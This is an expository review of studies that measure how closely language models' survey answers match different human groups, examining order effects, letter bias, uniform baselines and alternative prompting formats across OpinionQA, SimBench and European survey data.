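Text-davinci-003 might favour answers that are more common among liberals because of the answers' content. Its closer match to liberals than to conservatives could also come from order effects that remained after the options were shuffled once, or from liberals agreeing with one another more than conservatives do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected systematic biases but had no Pew results for this model.

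Order effects probably don't explain most of the lead. If the model's answers depended only on the letter, shuffling the options would make its choices random with respect to content. A model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 0.50 on average on yes-or-no questions. On a four-point scale, it averages 0.58 with an evenly spread group and 0.67 with a group that unanimously picks a middle option. After the shuffle, text-davinci-003 scored 0.682 with the overall US population, so the content of the options probably influenced many of its answers.

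The lead is also unlikely to be due to chance. If liberals and conservatives differed by 15 percentage points on a typical yes-or-no question and the letter alone decided the model's answer, each question would favour one group or the other at random. Over 1,498 questions, the average lead would typically be within about 0.004 of zero, far below the 0.047 that liberals kept after the shuffle.

The groups' unity is harder to rule out, but the base models' scores help. These models' answers were probably close to uniform, so a group that scores lower with them probably has more one-sided answers. The table uses the scores Santurkar and colleagues obtained after the shuffle. A negative number means the group named first scored lower.

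| Difference in alignment score | Mean of the four base models | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats minus Republicans | −0.005 | 0.047 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | −0.013 | 0.047 |
| Postgraduates minus less than high school | −0.032 | 0.039 |
| Income $100,000 or more, minus under $30,000 | −0.023 | 0.018 |
| Aged 65 or over, minus 18–29 | −0.029 | −0.017 |

If two groups differ only in how united they are, the more united group's advantage in score with a one-answer model is at most as large as its disadvantage with a uniform respondent. In the formula above, raising $d$ by 0.01 adds $(2a-1) \times 0.01$ to the score, which is never more than 0.01. With a uniform respondent, the same change lowers the score by 0.01.

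By this estimate, unity could explain at most 0.005 of the Democrats' lead of 0.047 and at most 0.013 of the liberals' lead. It could explain most of the postgraduates' lead and all of the wealthy group's lead. But people aged 65 or over seem to be more united than young adults, which should help them match a one-answer model, yet text-davinci-003 matches them less well. The model must therefore favor different answers from many older people.

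The estimate is rough because many Pew questions have more than two options and the base models were only approximately uniform. But it suggests that some of the three parts of the reported shift are better supported than others. The lean toward liberals is hard to explain without considering the content of the answers, while the lean toward the wealthy might only reflect how much wealthy respondents agree with one another.

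Santurkar and colleagues also sharpened each political group's answer distribution by raising each answer's share to the power of 1,000 and rescaling the results to sum to one. This puts nearly all of the distribution on the group's most common answer, even if the original split was 52 to 48. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden more than 99% approval. Because sharpening makes every group equally united, this match supports a real lean toward those groups' views. However, sharpening also exaggerates small majorities, so a few nearly tied questions could affect which group matches best.

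Training examples can shift a model's politics on subjects they never mention, so a real lean in the answers doesn't show that OpenAI's raters passed on their own opinions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The right-leaning version moved to the right on most other topics, such as criminal justice, and the left-leaning version moved to the left. The two versions also moved in opposite directions when they had to choose between options A and B, which a fixed preference for one letter could not cause.

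### Three Llama models that broke the trend

In the re-analysis of the Pew polls by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, three tuned models' alignment with a group was not correlated with the entropy of the group's answers when the options were in Pew's order. These models were Llama 2 70B Chat and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct. After the researchers averaged over many option orders, the three models' trends were very similar to those of their base models and all the other models.

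Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the three models had the most pre-training compute of those they considered. Compute alone can't explain why they were exceptions, because their base models had the same pre-training and were not. The additional training to follow instructions must have contributed.

Averaging changes a model's answer only if the answer depends on the order of the options. A model that put all its probability on the same answer in every order would still give one-sided answers after averaging. On yes-or-no questions, it would score 0.50 with the uniform baseline and higher with any group whose majority answer it usually gave. But after averaging, every model that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested on the Pew polls was closer to the uniform baseline than to any group. The three Llama models' departure from the trend therefore seems to have depended largely on the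 order of the options. The content of the options may still have had some effect, since averaging can hide a preference when letter bias is strong.

Text-davinci-003's answers might also become much flatter after averaging over many orders, as Llama's did. But its scores after one shuffle suggest that it would keep some of its preferences, and the lead of Democrats over Republicans might remain too.

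### Greater distance on divisive questions

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, found what looks like the opposite of the entropy trend. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 498 contentious questions from OpinionQA and told it to answer as a member of a group, such as people from the Northeast. The Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human answers grew with the entropy of the human answers.

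The result is what we would expect from a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer, usually the popular one. When such a model picks the popular answer, its distance from people is about 0.10 on a question that splits them 90 to 10, and about 0.45 on one that splits them 55 to 45. A near-uniform model would instead be closest to people on the questions that divide them most evenly.

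Hong and colleagues also tested whether the differences could be due to chance. For each question and group, they pooled the human and model answers, divided them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and measured how different the sets were. They repeated this many times to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. The model's answers differed significantly from those of about 35% of the groups on the questions with the lowest entropy, and from those of nearly all groups on the questions with the highest.

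These results compare different questions. A question that divides the whole country increases the model's distance from almost every group, so the trend can't show which group the model matches best. Finding that group requires comparing the groups on the same questions.

Hong and colleagues also counted the questions on which the model differed significantly from each group. It did so on at least 75% of questions for every group, and the share was relatively high for people aged 65 or over, the widowed and those who often attend religious services. Older and widowed people give unusually one-sided answers, so this suggests that agreement within a group does not alone determine how well a one-answer model matches it.

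However, this count is an imperfect way to rank groups. A significance test detects smaller differences when a group has more respondents, so a large group can have more significant differences than a small one even if the model is equally far from both. The model also received a different instruction for each group, so the results reflect both its default answers and its ability to imitate people.

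### How concentrated newer models' answers are

Tuned models released since then vary in how evenly they spread their answers. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models answer as real respondents to the International Social Survey Programme, which runs surveys in more than 30 countries. The prompt described each person's age, education, religion and other characteristics. They compared four models' answers to ten questions on family and health with the respondents' own.

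The human answers were already concentrated on a few options, and the answers of the four models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B) were generally more concentrated. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers were the most concentrated, while Qwen3-32B's tended to be more even. Ten questions are too few to rank the models reliably, but they show that tuning doesn't lead to the same spread in every model.

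The comparison also measures a different kind of spread from the first-token method, because Wang and colleagues combined answers given on behalf of many people. A model could put almost all its probability on one answer for each person and still produce varied answers overall, if that answer differed between people.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how much a model's answers vary when it simulates one person. They asked GPT-4o to answer 20 OpinionQA questions as each of five people, and repeated each pairing of person and question 50 times. The model gave the same answer every time in 57% of the pairings, and more than 90% of the time in 80% of them.

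Repetition alone can't show whether the content or the letter determined the answer. A simpler test by the same researchers shows that GPT-4o can respond to content and still give only one answer. They told it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B but still didn't mix the two answers.

Jang, Kim and Lee also compared base models with their tuned versions on five tasks of this kind. The table gives the average total variation distance from the requested distribution, where 0 is a perfect match:

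| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's tuning reportedly involved no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the effect doesn't require it. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the distance grew with each stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.44. Training Qwen2.5 further on large amounts of text without instructions did not increase the distance. This suggests that the problem comes from learning to follow instructions, not from additional training in general.

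Varying the order of the options and the wording of the questions made GPT-4o's survey answers more diverse. On 100 OpinionQA questions, each answered on behalf of 100 simulated people, this variation reduced the distance from the real Pew results by 21%, from 0.46 to about 0.36. So part of the model's certainty depended on the exact prompt.

Smaller models show similar differences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-4B and two older Gemma models on questions from three large opinion surveys. The prompts described a demographic group and asked for one answer. Before training, three of the four models concentrated their answers on too few options in all three surveys, and the fourth was closest to the human level of diversity. Training the models on people's actual answers brought the diversity of their responses closer to the population's,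 and training on more answers helped more.

Some models fall between the uniform and one-answer cases. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and the older Llama 3.1 70B. On a personality questionnaire with five options per question, answers given without a description of a person had a normalised entropy of about 0.53, compared with 0.95 for people. About 60% of the answers were the middle option, and the rest were at the two ends of the scale. Neither the uniform nor the one-answer arithmetic would be correct for such a model, and its alignment score would tend to favour groups whose answers balance around the middle of the scale.

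## Asking for written answers or percentages instead of a letter

Researchers get near-uniform answers when they measure the probabilities a model assigns to a few letters before it has written anything. One objection is that this method causes the uniformity. A model might clearly favour one side of an issue in a written answer, even if the let ‌ters' probabilities don't show it.

The objection has less force for base models. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that models such as GPT-3 follow instructions so poorly that their free text is hard to interpret as an answer. But base models do respond with a letter when the prompt calls for one. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models predict human answers, found that even a base model with half a billion parameters put as much as 0.98 of its probability on the answer letters.

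An instruction-tuned model is more likely to begin with "Sure" or to decline to answer. The probabilities it assigns to the letters then describe a reply it would rarely give.

### Eight prompts that still list the options

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly answered the objection by trying eight alternative prompts on the census questions, and their result held. The chat-style prompt comes closest to dealing with openings like "Sure", because it ends with the start of a reply, "my answer would be", for the model to complete.

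All eight prompts list the options, and for each one the researchers took the answer from the probabilities of the option letters. The check therefore covers the wording around a question, but not written answers, free-form opinions or stated percentages. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues limit their conclusion to multiple-choice prompting, and they cite evidence that the letter a model chooses may not match what it writes.

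### When the letter and the written answer differ

That evidence comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*. They gave six tuned models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each in ten random orders, and compared the most probable letter with the answer the model wrote. They matched written answers to options with a classifier that was 99% accurate on hand-labelled replies. The letter and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version.

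Refusals explain part of the gap. Llama 2 7B Chat refused to answer about half the time, either by choosing "Refused" or by declining in its own words. A survey that drops the "Refused" option and rescales the probabilities of the other letters turns many of these refusals into opinions. But the letter and the written answer also differed considerably on questions the models did answer.

Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six, but showing them a sample question with the answer "C" often increased it. With that sample, the most probable letter for Llama 2 70B Chat was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly over the letters.

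One of the eight prompts in the census study contains the same sample. Averaging over option orders makes the result near-uniform when a model is pulled toward C, just as it does when the pull is toward A. If a model reacts like Llama 2 70B Chat, an unchanged result under this prompt therefore adds little evidence that the options' content has no effect.

Written answers also tended to change less when the order of the options changed. Wang and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a model's ten answers to the same question, which is 0 if they are all the same. Under the least strict instruction, Llama 2 7B Chat had an entropy of 1.19 for its letters and 0.41 for its written answers. Mixtral 8x7B showed the opposite pattern, with 0.52 for its letters and 0.68 for its written answers. Some of the stability of written answers may come from refusals, since a model that refuses in every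 order has an entropy of 0.

*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, repeated the comparison on MMLU exam questions. The entropy figures below are for answers to the same question with the options in different orders.

| Model | Letter and text differ | Entropy of letters | Entropy of written answers | Accuracy of letters | Accuracy of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
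| Mistral 7B Instruct | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Written answers changed less than letter answers when the options were reordered, except in Mistral, whose letters and written answers usually agreed. In Gemma and the smaller Llama model, written answers also showed less letter bias than letter probabilities corrected with PriDe. Part of the problem is where researchers look for the letter, because Llama 2 begins its replies with a space and Gemma usually repeats "Answer:" first. Reading the letter probabilities after these openings helped slightly, but written answers were still more stable.

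Written answers still depend on the order of the options. In all four models, reordering the options changed the answers more than typing errors or swapped words did. The gain in stability may also be smaller on opinion questions, which have no correct answer to keep a model's choice consistent.

Neither study can show how strongly a model favors one answer, because both had the models write the most probable token at every step. A model that gave one answer a probability of 51% and another 49% could write the first every time. Measuring the spread of written answers requires many replies drawn at random.

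### Forced choices and free answers

Many tuned models don't pick an option when researchers don't insist on it. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

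Without such pressure, Zephyr 7B and three of four GPT models never gave a valid answer. A version of Mistral 7B gave valid answers to 75.8% of the propositions, the highest rate among the ten models. Of 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model can't hold an opinion. In 63 replies the model argued for both sides, and in 22 for one side. Rescaled letter probabilities can't represent most of these replies, because rescaling assigns all the probability to the four options.

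The Llama 2 models answered with only the label when told to, but stopped doing so when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

Röttger and colleagues then removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write freely, for example in a blog post, but still take a clear stance. They used ten versions of this prompt, and GPT-4 judged whether each text agreed or disagreed with the proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

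The answers moved in only one direction, which suggests that the models tend to agree in one format, to disagree in the other, or both. If the free texts had revealed opinions that the multiple-choice format hid, we would expect some changes in each direction. The agreeing options also come last in the questionnaire, and Röttger and colleagues did not vary the order, so a preference for late options could contribute.

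The models' free-text answers were somewhat less sensitive to wording. With multiple choice, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to differently worded prompts on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. With free text, GPT-3.5 did so on 13 and Mistral on 10. On some propositions, the answer stayed the same regardless of how the question was asked. A tuned model can therefore lean consistently on particular issues, even though its overall political position depends on the format. Most of the changes to economic answers moved the models to the right, and most of the changes to social answers made them more libertarian.

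*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses forced choices because the format makes large comparisons practical. It cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different political tests, and limits its conclusions to positions on the questionnaire it uses. Agreement between tests is reassuring only if their formats differ, because a tendency caused by a shared format could appear in all of them.

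### Reversed scales and neutral options

Format also affects which country a model seems to resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-point scales to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the scale, so that "1" meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". Separately, they varied whether the model had to reply with only the number or the option's full text.

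All five models' answers changed significantly when the format changed. To judge the size of the changes, the researchers placed every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the changes with the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. The average effect of a format change was often larger than this typical difference between countries.

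This weakens the case for written answers as a remedy. The models here wrote their replies, and switching between a number and the option's text was one of the changes that affected the results.

Khan and colleagues also had the models act as recruiters and compare job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two versions that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their apparent preference on three of the six cultural dimensions. So letting a model write more before it answers can change the result, and it isn't clear which result to trust.

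Their clearest example shows the effect of adding a neutral option. In earlier research, GPT-4o seemed to value human lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between saving people in two countries. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o again ranked the countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint for every pair.

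Answering neutrally is different from spreading probability almost evenly across the letters. A model that always chooses "No preference" puts all its probability on one option, while one that picks uniformly at random would choose it only a fifth of the time. On a survey without a neutral option, however, a model that tends toward neutrality cannot give a neutral answer, and its probabilities may instead reflect small effects of the format.

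### Stating percentages for a population

Another approach is to ask the model how a group's answers would be divided among the options. In SimBench, the prompt describes a group, such as US-based workers on the job site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and tells the model that it is that group. It then asks the model to estimate "what percentage of your group would choose each option". The model writes a whole number for each option, and the researchers rescale the numbers if they don't add up to 100. The resulting answer distribution doesn't depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the letters.

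Predicting a group's answers is a different task from giving one's own. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked crowd workers to answer a survey question themselves and then estimate how a group would answer. A gun owner can correctly estimate that most Americans don't own a gun. Likewise, accurate percentages from a model show how well it can predict people's answers, not which group's opinions it shares.

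An appendix to SimBench compares stated percentages with letter probabilities in several tuned models. A score of 0 means a model came no closer to the human answers than giving every option the same probability would. Every tuned model tested scored higher with stated percentages, and many scored far below 0 with letter probabilities. Base models did reasonably well with letter probabilities, so Hu and colleagues use those for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones.

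A model has to put too much probability on the wrong options to score far below 0. Near-uniform answers would score close to 0, so the tuned models' low scores don't mean that their letter probabilities were near uniform. In the census study, the tuned models' answers looked flatter because the researchers had averaged them over many orders of the options. SimBench instead uses a single prompt per question for the general population, so letter and position bias can make the answers more one-sided.

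Meister and colleagues found the same gap between what a model can state and how it chooses. When they told a model how often a biased coin landed on heads, the probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from those odds. The percentages it wrote were much closer, and so was the share of heads when it wrote out 30 flips.

They then compared the methods on OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people would read. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, where lower is better. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide letter probabilities.

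| Model | Stated percentages | Series of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |

A respondent that gave every option equal probability would score 0.363 (lower is better), which beats all three sets of letter probabilities but none of the sets of stated percentages. The letter probabilities did slightly better than uniform on GlobalOpinionQA alone, scoring 0.442 to 0.484 against 0.486. The human answers there were more one-sided, so putting too much probability on one option hurt the models' scores less.

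The letter probabilities contain some information about people's answers. Meister and colleagues flattened them by raising each to a power and rescaling, which keeps the options in the same order. They chose the power that best fitted the human answers. GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273, well below the uniform baseline, so its main fault was giving too much probability to its top choices. Llama's fell only to 0.469, even though enough flattening would make any distribution uniform and bring its distance to about 0.363. The search for the best power may have stopped too early.

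In half of the conditions behind these averages, the prompt helped the models by including the group's real answers to five similar questions. The predictions can reflect stereotypes. Prompted only with a description of the group, the models gave Democrats a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a given book, when the real share was 12%. Crowd workers who guessed other people's answers did almost as well on the two US surveys as the best model, GPT-4, with a distance of 0.250 against 0.204.

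The advantage of stated percentages depends on the model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models do better when they state percentages than when they are prompted repeatedly and their answers are collected. Models trained to imitate human behaviour tend to do better with repeated prompting. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranks second by repeated answers and last by stated percentages.

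*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam et al., 2025) compares these methods on three surveys using OpinionQA's alignment score. When the prompt didn't describe a group, five large models averaged 0.80 with stated percentages and 0.64 when the researchers drew five single answers and counted them. Part of this gap comes from drawing so few answers. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, even a perfect simulator would average only 0.81 with five answers.

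Their smaller test of letter probabilities is less favourable to stated percentages than SimBench's. On OpinionQA, again without a group description, the scores were:

| Model | Letter probabilities | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.754 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.789 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.826 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.883 | – |

Stated percentages were better for the two largest models and much worse for the 11-billion-parameter one. The smaller Llama models often refused or didn't follow the required format. The smallest has no score for stated percentages, but its letter probabilities scored highest of all. Near-uniform probabilities could produce such a score even if they contained no information about people's opinions, though Kambhatla and colleagues don't report how evenly the model spread its answers.

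The researchers also corrected the models' distributions with a regression trained on human answers, which predicts the share of people who chose each option from the share the model gave it. This raised the scores in 94.8% of the settings and made the models more alike. On the World Values Survey, the five large models had 15 corrected scores without group descriptions, and nine of these were exactly 0.803. Those nine scores came from four models and included all three ways of collecting answers.

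This is probably because those models' answers contained no useful information for the regression. It would then predict the same share for every option, which rescales to the uniform distribution. If so, 0.803 is the score of a uniform respondent on these questions. Before the correction, the stated percentages of four of the five models scored between 0.646 and 0.752, so they matched people less well than equal percentages would have.

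## Later comparisons with human groups and the uniform baseline

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues score a model by how much closer it comes to people's answers than a respondent who gives every option an equal percentage, so a model gains almost nothing by answering evenly. When a study lacks such a uniform baseline, readers have to work out for themselves whether flat or mid-scale answers could have produced its results.

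### What a SimBench score means

SimBench combines 20 datasets whose participants come from more than 130 countries. The datasets include OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, and personality questionnaires. Hu and colleagues had 45 models predict the answers of broad populations in 7,167 cases and of narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, in another 6,343 cases.

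The score uses total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' shares. On a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the two shares of "Yes". If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ the uniform distribution, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

An exact prediction scores 100, the uniform distribution scores 0, and a prediction further from the human answers than that scores below 0.

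Hu and colleagues' best model scores about 41, which means only that its error is about 41% smaller than a uniform respondent's. They say that the model is closer to uniform than to people, but that doesn't follow from the score. For example, if 70% of people answer "Yes", a uniform respondent is off by 0.20. Models that predict 58% and 82% are both off by 0.12, so both score 40, but only the first is closer to uniform than to the human answer.

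The formula works poorly on questions that divide people almost evenly. If people split 52 to 48, the uniform respondent is off by only 0.02, so a model that predicts 60 to 40, and is off by 0.08, scores −300. If the split is exactly even, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the denominator with the uniform respondent's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.20, the same prediction scores 60.

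This keeps the score stable, but the uniform respondent now scores 0 only on average over a dataset. If the average distance is 0.20, it scores 90 on the question that splits people 52 to 48 and −100 on one that splits them 90 to 10. It would likewise score 25 with a group whose answers are on average 0.15 from uniform, and −25 with a group at 0.25. SimBench therefore protects its overall scores from the entropy effect, but not comparisons between groups within a dataset.

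### The scores of 45 models

The table gives a selection of the scores, averaged over the broad populations and the narrower groups:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tuned | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Tuned | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Tuned | 34.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Tuned | 28.40 |
| OLMo-2 32B | Base | 15.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tuned | −0.15 |
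| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | Tuned | −21.36 |

Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Seven of those ten were tuned. Scores generally rose with model size, but letting a model reason first made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with reasoning (39.46) than without it.

Near-uniform answers can't explain the highest scores, because a uniform respondent scores 0 overall. Claude's average distance from the human answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform baseline, so the model must have some information about how people answer.

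The base models' lower scores are less conclusive, because Hu and colleagues read those models' answers from letter probabilities without averaging over different option orders. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every question, and the popular answer is option A on three-quarters of the questions. A model that always gives "A" a probability of 0.60 is off by 0.10 on those questions and by 0.30 on the rest, or 0.15 on average. The uniform respondent is off by 0.20, so the model scores 25, more than any base model in SimBench, even though its answers don't depend on the questions' content. Researchers therefore still need to vary the order of the options when they use a uniform baseline.

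### Tuning and divisive questions

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on questions with different amounts of human disagreement. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as the normalised entropy of the human answers rose, and disappeared at about 0.8. On the most divisive questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

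They attribute this to how each kind of model is trained. A base model learns to give some probability to everything that people write, while tuning with human ratings concentrates probability on the answer with the highest reward. On this view, tuning removes some of the diversity of human opinion that base models preserve.

But a near-uniform base model would produce the same pattern even if it had learned nothing about that diversity, because its answers are furthest from people's answers on questions where people agree. Tuning therefore has the most room to improve the match on those questions.

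A regression by Hu and colleagues suggests that base models are not simply uniform. The models' distance from people fell by about 0.25 for each one-point rise in the normalised entropy of people's answers. On yes-or-no questions, a uniform respondent's distance would fall faster. If people's answers shift from a 90–10 split to a 60–40 split, its distance falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97, a rate of about 0.6. The base models' shallower slope could mean that they respond to the content of the questions. Letter bias would also make the slope shallower, because a model that strongly favours "A" is often far from people even when they are evenly divided.

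Hu and colleagues also used statistics to try to separate the effects of tuning. They estimate that tuning subtracts 1.74 points by making answers less spread out and adds 6.46 points in other ways, probably through better instruction following. However, only the tuned models stated percentages, so some of the 6.46 points may come from that difference in method.

### Lower scores for specific groups

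When Hu and colleagues asked five of the best models to predict a specific group's answers instead of the whole population's, every model's average score fell, by 1.27 to 4.61 points. The fall was largest for groups defined by how religious their members are (9.91 points) and smallest for men and women (1.24). Hu and colleagues conclude that specific groups are harder for models to simulate, especially religious and political ones.

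Part of this fall would occur even if a model ignored the description of the group. Suppose that half of a population is religious, and that 80% of religious people and 20% of the others answer "Yes", so the population splits 50 to 50. A model that always predicted 50 to 50 would be exactly right about the population but off by 0.30 for each group.

The same holds for any fixed prediction. Its average distance from the groups in a population, weighted by group size, is never smaller than its distance from the population as a whole. The difference can be large when the groups disagree strongly. Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, and note that this probably makes the fall an upper bound.

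The larger fall for religious groups could therefore reflect how much those groups differ from one another rather than a special weakness in simulating religious people. One could distinguish these explanations by comparing the model's prediction for each group with its prediction for the general population. If the group description helped, the group prediction should be closer to the group's real answers than the general prediction is.

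### Newer models

In November 2026, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* still gave 40.80 as the best SimBench score. Other tests with newer models suggest that greater general ability hasn't solved the problem of spread.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares simulated participants with real ones in 15 social science studies. Three frontier models matched the human answer distributions less closely than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model. In one study, all three gave the same answer for every simulated participant in the same condition. Chiron, a model trained on data from other studies of this kind, had a distribution error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other models.

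These are simulations of experiments, so they don't show which group a model resembles by default. But they suggest that for newer tuned models, the artifact to look for often comes from giving a single answer rather than from answering uniformly.

### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten recent model configurations with the 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large. The researchers asked each model 47 questions in English about values and opinions. They asked each question 20 times and kept the model's most common answer. The main analysis uses only the questions that every model answered.

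They compare the model with each person separately. If person $p$ gives answer $a_{p,q}$ to question $q$ and model $m$ gives $a_{m,q}$, the score is

$$A_{p,m,q} = 1 - \frac{|a_{p,q} - a_{m,q}|}{R_q}$$

where $R_q$ is the range of the scale. (The paper also describes it as the number of options, which would make the scores slightly higher.) On a scale from 0 to 10, a person who answers 7 and a model that answers 5 have a score of 0.8. The researchers average this over the questions for each person, and then over the people in each group.

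For a single question, the group average equals the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues would give a model that puts all its probability on one answer. The entropy effect for uniform respondents therefore doesn't apply directly, but a model that answers in the middle of the scale can align more closely with centrist groups.

The invented groups in this table answer a question on a five-point scale:

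| Group's shares for answers 1 to 5 | Score if the model answers 3 | Score if the model answers 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrist: 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| Mostly high: 0, 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Mostly low: 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.675 | 0.425 |

If the model answers 3, it scores the same with two groups that hold opposite views, and higher with centrists. A model that chose 3 because it had no view on the question would also get these scores. If the model answers 4, it scores higher with one of the opposing groups than with the other.

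### Which Europeans the models matched

The models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and more comfortable finances, and to those who were less religious and more interested in politics. They were also slightly closer to women than to men. Wightman and colleagues describe the group patterns as similar across models, with some exceptions. For example, some models were closer to young people and others to old people, and Claude Opus 4.7 was very slightly closer to men.

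Most of the gaps are small. On average across the models, people most comfortable with their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those least comfortable, about 0.15 of a step on a five-point scale. The gap between Protestants and Muslims was 0.051. The largest gap, between Sweden and Bulgaria, was 0.09, or just over a third of a step.

Agreement between the models doesn't by itself show that they share these groups' values. The OpinionQA base models also ranked many groups in the same order, and the groups' own answers probably explain much of that. However, Wightman and colleagues tested one way such an artifact could arise.

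The researchers measured how far each person's answers were, on average, from the middle of the scale and compared this distance with the person's score. They also calculated scores for an imaginary model that always answers at the exact midpoint. Some groups scored higher than others with this model, but the pattern differed from that of the real models. The researchers conclude that the extremeness of people's answers doesn't explain the main findings, though it may affect some groups' scores.

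The effect was clearest for models that often answer near the middle. The examples in the main text are Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, while those in an appendix are Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. These three models also have the highest overall scores, at 0.745 for Opus 4.7, 0.708 for Mistral Large and 0.703 for Opus 4.6, compared with 0.581 for GPT-5.5. We would expect mid-scale answers to score well because the middle of a five-point scale is never more than two steps from anyone's answer. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model shares Europeans' values.

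The midpoint test also can't detect an advantage for groups whose answers are close to the European norm. If a hypothetical respondent who always gave the most common European answer also scored higher with Swedes than with Bulgarians, a model could match Swedes better just by knowing which answers are popular in Europe. Wightman and colleagues don't report this comparison.

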